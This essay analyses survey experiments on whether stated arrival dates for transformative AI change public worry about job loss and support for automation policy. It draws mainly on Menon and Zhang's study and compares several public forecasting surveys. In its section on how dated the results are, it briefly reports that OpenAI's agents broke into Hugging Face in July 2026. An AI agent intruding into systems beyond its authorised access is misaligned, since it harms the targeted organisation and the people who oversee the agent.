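Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The text called this "transformative AI" and gave its arrival date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. Those dates were then about two, six and 36 years away. The fourth group, the control, received no date.

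Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated how worried they were about losing their job and how strongly they supported several policies, including limits on automation, a universal basic income, and public money for retraining workers.

According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these three policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

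UC Merced's own news article, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is inconsistent about worry. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, then that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. The second statement fits the abstract better. The article also reports that people who read about AI's rapid development expected automation somewhat sooner, but that the change was too small to matter much.

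### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

The abstract and the news article describe the effects in words such as "modest", without numbers, but the sample size gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If each of the four groups had 610 people and about half of each group said they were worried, the difference between any two groups would have a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. The margin for the difference between the three dated groups combined and the control group would be about 4.6 points.

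The invented results below would produce the pattern that Menon and Zhang reported.

| Text | Worried | Difference from control | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 50% | – | – |
| 2026 | 54% | 4 points | 5.6 |
| 2030 | 55% | 5 points | 5.6 |
| 2060 | 57% | 7 points | 5.6 |
| Any date | 55.3% | 5.3 points | 4.6 |

Of the three groups, only the 2060 group differs significantly from the control group here, although the three combined also do. But the 2060 group is just 3 points above the 2026 group, well within the margin of error, so this result would not show that the distant date worried people more than the near one.

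ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* said that the 2060 forecast had "actually generated more worry" than the 2026 forecast. Average worry may have been higher in the 2060 group, but the claim needs a direct comparison of the two groups, and the published summaries mention only a significant increase for 2060. That increase could also be due to chance. If none of the texts had any effect, three comparisons with the control group would still give at least one significant result up to 14% of the time.

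An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of three or four percentage points, but it is good evidence against a large effect, such as a near date making an extra fifth of the public worried.

### What people expect when nobody gives them a date

A stated date should affect people differently depending on what they already expect. Public expectations differ widely between surveys, with typical answers ranging from a few years to "never".

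The earliest dates come from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the nonprofit Sentience Institute runs with nationally representative samples of US adults. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes two rounds in 2023 with about 1,100 people each. *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a summary of the results, reports median estimates of two years until AI has "general intelligence" and five years each for human-level AI, sentient AI and superintelligence. Counting from 2023, the superintelligence estimate falls in 2028.

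The answers suggest that people did not distinguish these milestones the way researchers do. They put "general intelligence" three years before human-level AI, but gave human-level AI and superintelligence the same median. Five years may just be a round number for "soon". As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the medians may also leave out people who think the event will never happen.

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. The survey made "never" easy to choose, because it first asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments and asked when only if the person said yes. The six included "superintelligent machines beyond human control" and computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans.

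| Expected in | Uncontrollable superintelligence | AI doing all jobs as well as humans |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1–5 years | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| 6–10 years | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| 11–15 years | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| 16–20 years | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| More than 20 years | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Never | 66.1% | 71.6% |

The 66.1% who answered "never" did not all reject superintelligence, because the question combined two claims, that machines will become superintelligent and that people will lose control of them. Someone who expected a superintelligence in 2035 but thought people would control it had to answer no.

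The table also supports two very different headlines. The median Swede thinks uncontrollable superintelligence will never come, but among the third who think it will, the median estimate is about 15 years, or 2039. Like LEAP's 2050 for AGI, that date is conditional, and it leaves out two thirds of the respondents.

More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to do every job as well as a person can. This is odd because a superintelligence should be able to do most jobs, though it might lack a suitable body for some. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their question about jobs resembles AI Impacts' question about full automation of labour, so its wording may have made people more sceptical in the same way.

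Among respondents who expected superintelligence, older people tended to give earlier dates (a correlation of −0.19) and people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to give later ones (0.14), though both relationships were weak.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's public sample when it expected a much more modest achievement, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median member of the public said 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The institute's summary gives no date for AGI from the public.

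LEAP's public and experts gave almost the same forecast for the near future. The public expected the longest such task AI could manage at the end of 2026 to take a person 3 hours, and the experts expected 3.4. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the public expected it to double in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes 1.4 more doublings, but the public's median date for 8 hours was about ten years later. The two medians imply that each doubling would then take about seven years. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model before the survey closed, so AI had already passed the public's forecast for the end of the year.

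The AIMS respondents put superintelligence in 2028, nine years before LEAP's public expects AI to handle a day's programming reliably. Any superintelligence could do that, so at least one of the two forecasts will turn out to be badly wrong. The surveys differ in more than wording, since LEAP's public answered three years later and most of them had taken part in earlier forecasting studies.

Differences in definition don't always explain such gaps. In *High-level machine intelligence*, an earlier study of American opinion, GovAI's researchers doubted that different definitions explained why the public and experts gave different dates, partly because a pilot survey in July 2017 had given similar results with the experts' definition. But the Swedish "never" and the AIMS "five years" are so far apart that the format of the questions probably matters a great deal.

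### Why the stated year made so little difference

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If disbelief is the explanation, the 2026 text should have worked only on people who found it credible. The experiment did not measure how credible participants found the experts' forecasts, so it can't confirm this explanation. The 2060 result supports it only weakly, because it may not differ from the 2026 result.

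A later study shows that the source of a warning can limit its effect. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, tested messages arguing that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found the messages fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The messages relied on the company leaders' authority, so the result is better evidence of whom people trust than of which dates they believe.

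Another possibility is that participants had already made up their minds. Menon and Zhang call beliefs about automation "stubborn", and LEAP provides some support for this. Its public panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Over nine months of AI news, from summer 2025 to spring 2026, their average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

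But people can firmly believe that AI is important without being sure when superintelligence will arrive. If Americans in 2024 had expected it by 2028, as the AIMS medians suggest, the 2030 text would have been no news to many of them and the 2060 text should have reassured them. If they were more like the Swedes, most of whom expected no such AI at all, any of the three dates should have increased their worry. The pooled result fits the second case better. The large differences between surveys also suggest that many people have no settled date in mind.

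Prior beliefs could hide an effect as well as prevent one. A person who expects transformative AI in 2040 might become more worried after reading "2026" and less worried after reading "2060", while someone who expects it in 2100 might become more worried after reading either. Averaging their responses would hide this difference. In survey experiments on fear of automation, Arntz found that information about automation's effects on employment changed people's policy preferences in different and sometimes opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs. Researchers could test whether the same happens with AI timelines by asking participants for their own dates before they read the text, then comparing those who gave early dates with those who gave late ones.

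The treatment may also have been too weak. One short text is a small part of what a person has heard about AI, and a reader can forget the year it gives within minutes. A weak treatment would have small effects on every question, which is roughly what Menon and Zhang found, although the texts together did raise concern about unemployment. Testing repeated or more vivid messages would help show whether people barely noticed the texts or didn't believe them, because such messages should have more effect on people who barely noticed than on people who didn't believe.

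Finally, the texts were about jobs. A date for superintelligence might alarm people more than a date for automation, because superintelligence could threaten their lives as well as their incomes. The available evidence makes this less likely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. This suggests that Menon and Zhang gave their dates a better chance of prompting people to act by writing about jobs. But the message test did not compare different dates, and a message can frighten people without mobilizing them.

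More than one of these explanations could be true, and the published results don't show which are. Disbelief best fits the one significant result for a single date, but that explanation depends on a difference that could be due to chance.

### Worry and support for policies

The lack of an effect on policy views is less surprising than the lack of an effect on worry. Zhang's list of publications, *Research*, includes a 2022 paper subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences". The review *AI labor politics* groups the newer experiment with other studies in which robots and AI did not provoke a "rage against the machine". It also cites evidence that the actual adoption of robots has increased support for the far right and for economic nationalism. People may respond politically to automation when it reaches their workplace or town, but hardly at all when they read that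 it is coming.

People may also support policies on AI for reasons unrelated to how soon superintelligence will arrive. In its first round of tests, Engagious found that respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Anthis and colleagues report that 63% of Americans in the 2023 AIMS survey supported banning AI smarter than humans. Campaigners for such a ban may therefore gain little by persuading people that the danger is near.

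### Do near dates cause panic, or get people to act?

People in Menon and Zhang's experiment did not panic when told that AI could replace workers within two years, nor did they ask the government to do more. This is awkward both for forecasters who hide an early date to avoid frightening the public and for those who emphasize one to win support for regulation, because both effects are probably small.

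The experiment can't settle the whole dispute, though. It measured people's reactions immediately after they read one text, whereas the public hears about AI for months from many sources. It also gave everyone something to read, so it couldn't test whether an early date attracts more readers. A title such as *AI 2027* may attract people who would have ignored a later year, and some of them may be officials with far more influence than the average adult. An early date could therefore have a large effect without changing the average opinion of people who read it.

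The results are also old. Menon and Zhang ran the experiment before *AI 2027* came out, before OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. Many workers now worry about losing work to AI. In a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The figure was 50% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans.

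*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, says this anxiety had not yet become a strong political demand. It notes that AI was not among the 20 issues Americans considered most important, but cites a survey in which AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue. People who would have ignored a near date in 2024 might find it more believable now.

Newer experiments have mostly studied other aspects of opinion about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to learn why AI has not become a strongly polarizing political issue. Another study, registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), randomly assigned participants in June to one of three video conditions. Videos could be a stronger treatment than a short text. The study's outcomes include support for redistribution and AI regulation, and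 whether people sign up to learn new skills. Neither study appears to have compared arrival dates, so Menon and Zhang's remains the most direct test.

Once 2026 has passed, Menon and Zhang could ask their original participants how far they trust a new forecast of transformative AI. If those who read "2026" trust it less than those who read "2060", the difference would be the first direct measurement of how much trust forecasters lose when they miss a date. The difference might be small, since many participants have probably forgotten the year they read.
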